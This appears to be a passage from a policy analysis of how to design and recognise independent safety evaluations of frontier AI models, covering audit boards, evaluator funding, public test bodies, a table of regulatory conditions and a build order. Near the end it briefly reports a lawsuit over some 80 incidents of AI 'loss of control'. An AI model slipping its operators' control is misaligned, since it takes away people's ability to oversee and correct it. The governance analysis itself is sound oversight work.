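Other proposals deal mainly with the standards themselves. Manheim and colleagues want an audit standards board that would keep updating methods, which would raise the minimum that a cheap evaluator has to meet. Paskov and colleagues' taskforce would do similar work within the EU's AI institutions, and its standards would cover, among other things, whether other evaluators can reproduce a result and whether it holds outside the test. Better rules alone would not stop an evaluator from cutting corners. The taskforce would have an advantage, though, because the AI Office could question a suspicious report and the Commission could order its own evaluation.

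Kalkar and colleagues would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Their fund administrator would consider the quality of each evaluator's past work, so evaluators would still have a reason to improve. This also deals with Scholl's complaint that random assignment destroys competition. But the administrator would have to recognise good work, or evaluators would compete to write impressive bids. The design also depends on several institutions, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that these mostly don't exist yet or have no mandate for this work. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author, runs an evaluation company that might benefit from the fund.

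The most sensitive tests may not need a market of private evaluators. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared audit systems in other industries and recommended that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need deep access to a model. Private firms could audit governance and security under public supervision. A government institute has no clients to lose, so Scholl's objection doesn't apply. It could still come under political pressure, for example if it found a danger in a model that its own government used. It would also need many experts. Stein and colleagues suggest that a large jurisdiction might require hundreds of staff.

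These designs can be combined. Public institutes could run tests that involve classified information, accredited evaluators could do most of the other work, and a separate body could inspect both. If a government could afford only one new institution, an inspector would probably be the best choice, because the evidence for inspection is stronger than for any particular standard or payment method.

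### The least a regulator would need

A regulator can recognise a standard without all of this in place, but it needs more as it gives up more of its own discretion or other people's legal rights. Each row below assumes the conditions in the rows above it are met.

| Form of recognition | Least the regulator would need | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Mention in guidance | A free public text, disclosure of who wrote and funded it, and a warning that the mention approves no evaluator | The standard-setter and the regulator, without new powers |
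| Acceptance as evidence | Signed statements on access, payment, staff ties and redactions; the full report on request; freedom to reject a weak report | Evaluators and developers, by contract |
| Presumption of conformity | Validated tests for the risk in question, accredited evaluators, outside reviews of their files, and a quick way to withdraw the presumption | An accreditor and independent researchers, with a law to create the presumption |
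| Liability shield | Evaluators whom the developer neither chooses nor pays directly, penalties for false statements, and loss of the shield if the developer withholds evidence or materially changes the model | A legislature and an independent fund |
| Compulsory standard | A legal right of access, enough competent evaluators, fast updates, and public-interest oversight of the standard-setter | A legislature, a regulator and a reformed standard-setter |

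The largest step is from accepting evidence to granting a presumption, because the burden of proof then moves to the regulator, which will struggle to meet it if nobody has inspected the evaluator's work. Judging by the evidence as of late 2026, no standard for testing dangerous capabilities in frontier models is ready to support such a presumption.

A liability shield needs stricter conditions on payment because the injured people who lose their claims had no say in choosing the evaluator. A compulsory standard would have to be demanding enough that doing the minimum was still useful. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a legal requirement.

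### What to build first

Private bodies and regulators could build these conditions roughly in this order:

1. **Standard contract terms.** These would cover evaluators' right to report refusals, limits on redaction, protection from retaliation, and access for reviewers. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a longer assessment in early 2027, which would be a good time to ask for better terms. Evaluators should ask together, because a developer can easily replace one that asks alone.
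2. **Proficiency tests and repeat evaluations.** Donors or a voluntary fund could pay for these. They would show which evaluators find real problems and which methods give consistent results.
3. **Accreditation and file reviews.** An accreditor that started before the tests would have to judge evaluators mainly on their paperwork.
4. **Demand from public buyers and insurers.** Once they asked for accredited evaluations, losing accreditation would cost an evaluator money.
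5. **Legislation on access, fees and penalties.** By this stage lawmakers could refer to evaluators and methods with a record, and they would know roughly what the work costs.

Legislatures may not follow this order. Congress created the PCAOB within a year of Enron's bankruptcy, and public anger about AI incidents could produce a law just as quickly. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in some 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A legislature that wants to act early should start with a right of access, because private bodies cannot create one. It should not grant presumptions or liability shields until someone is inspecting the evaluators' work.
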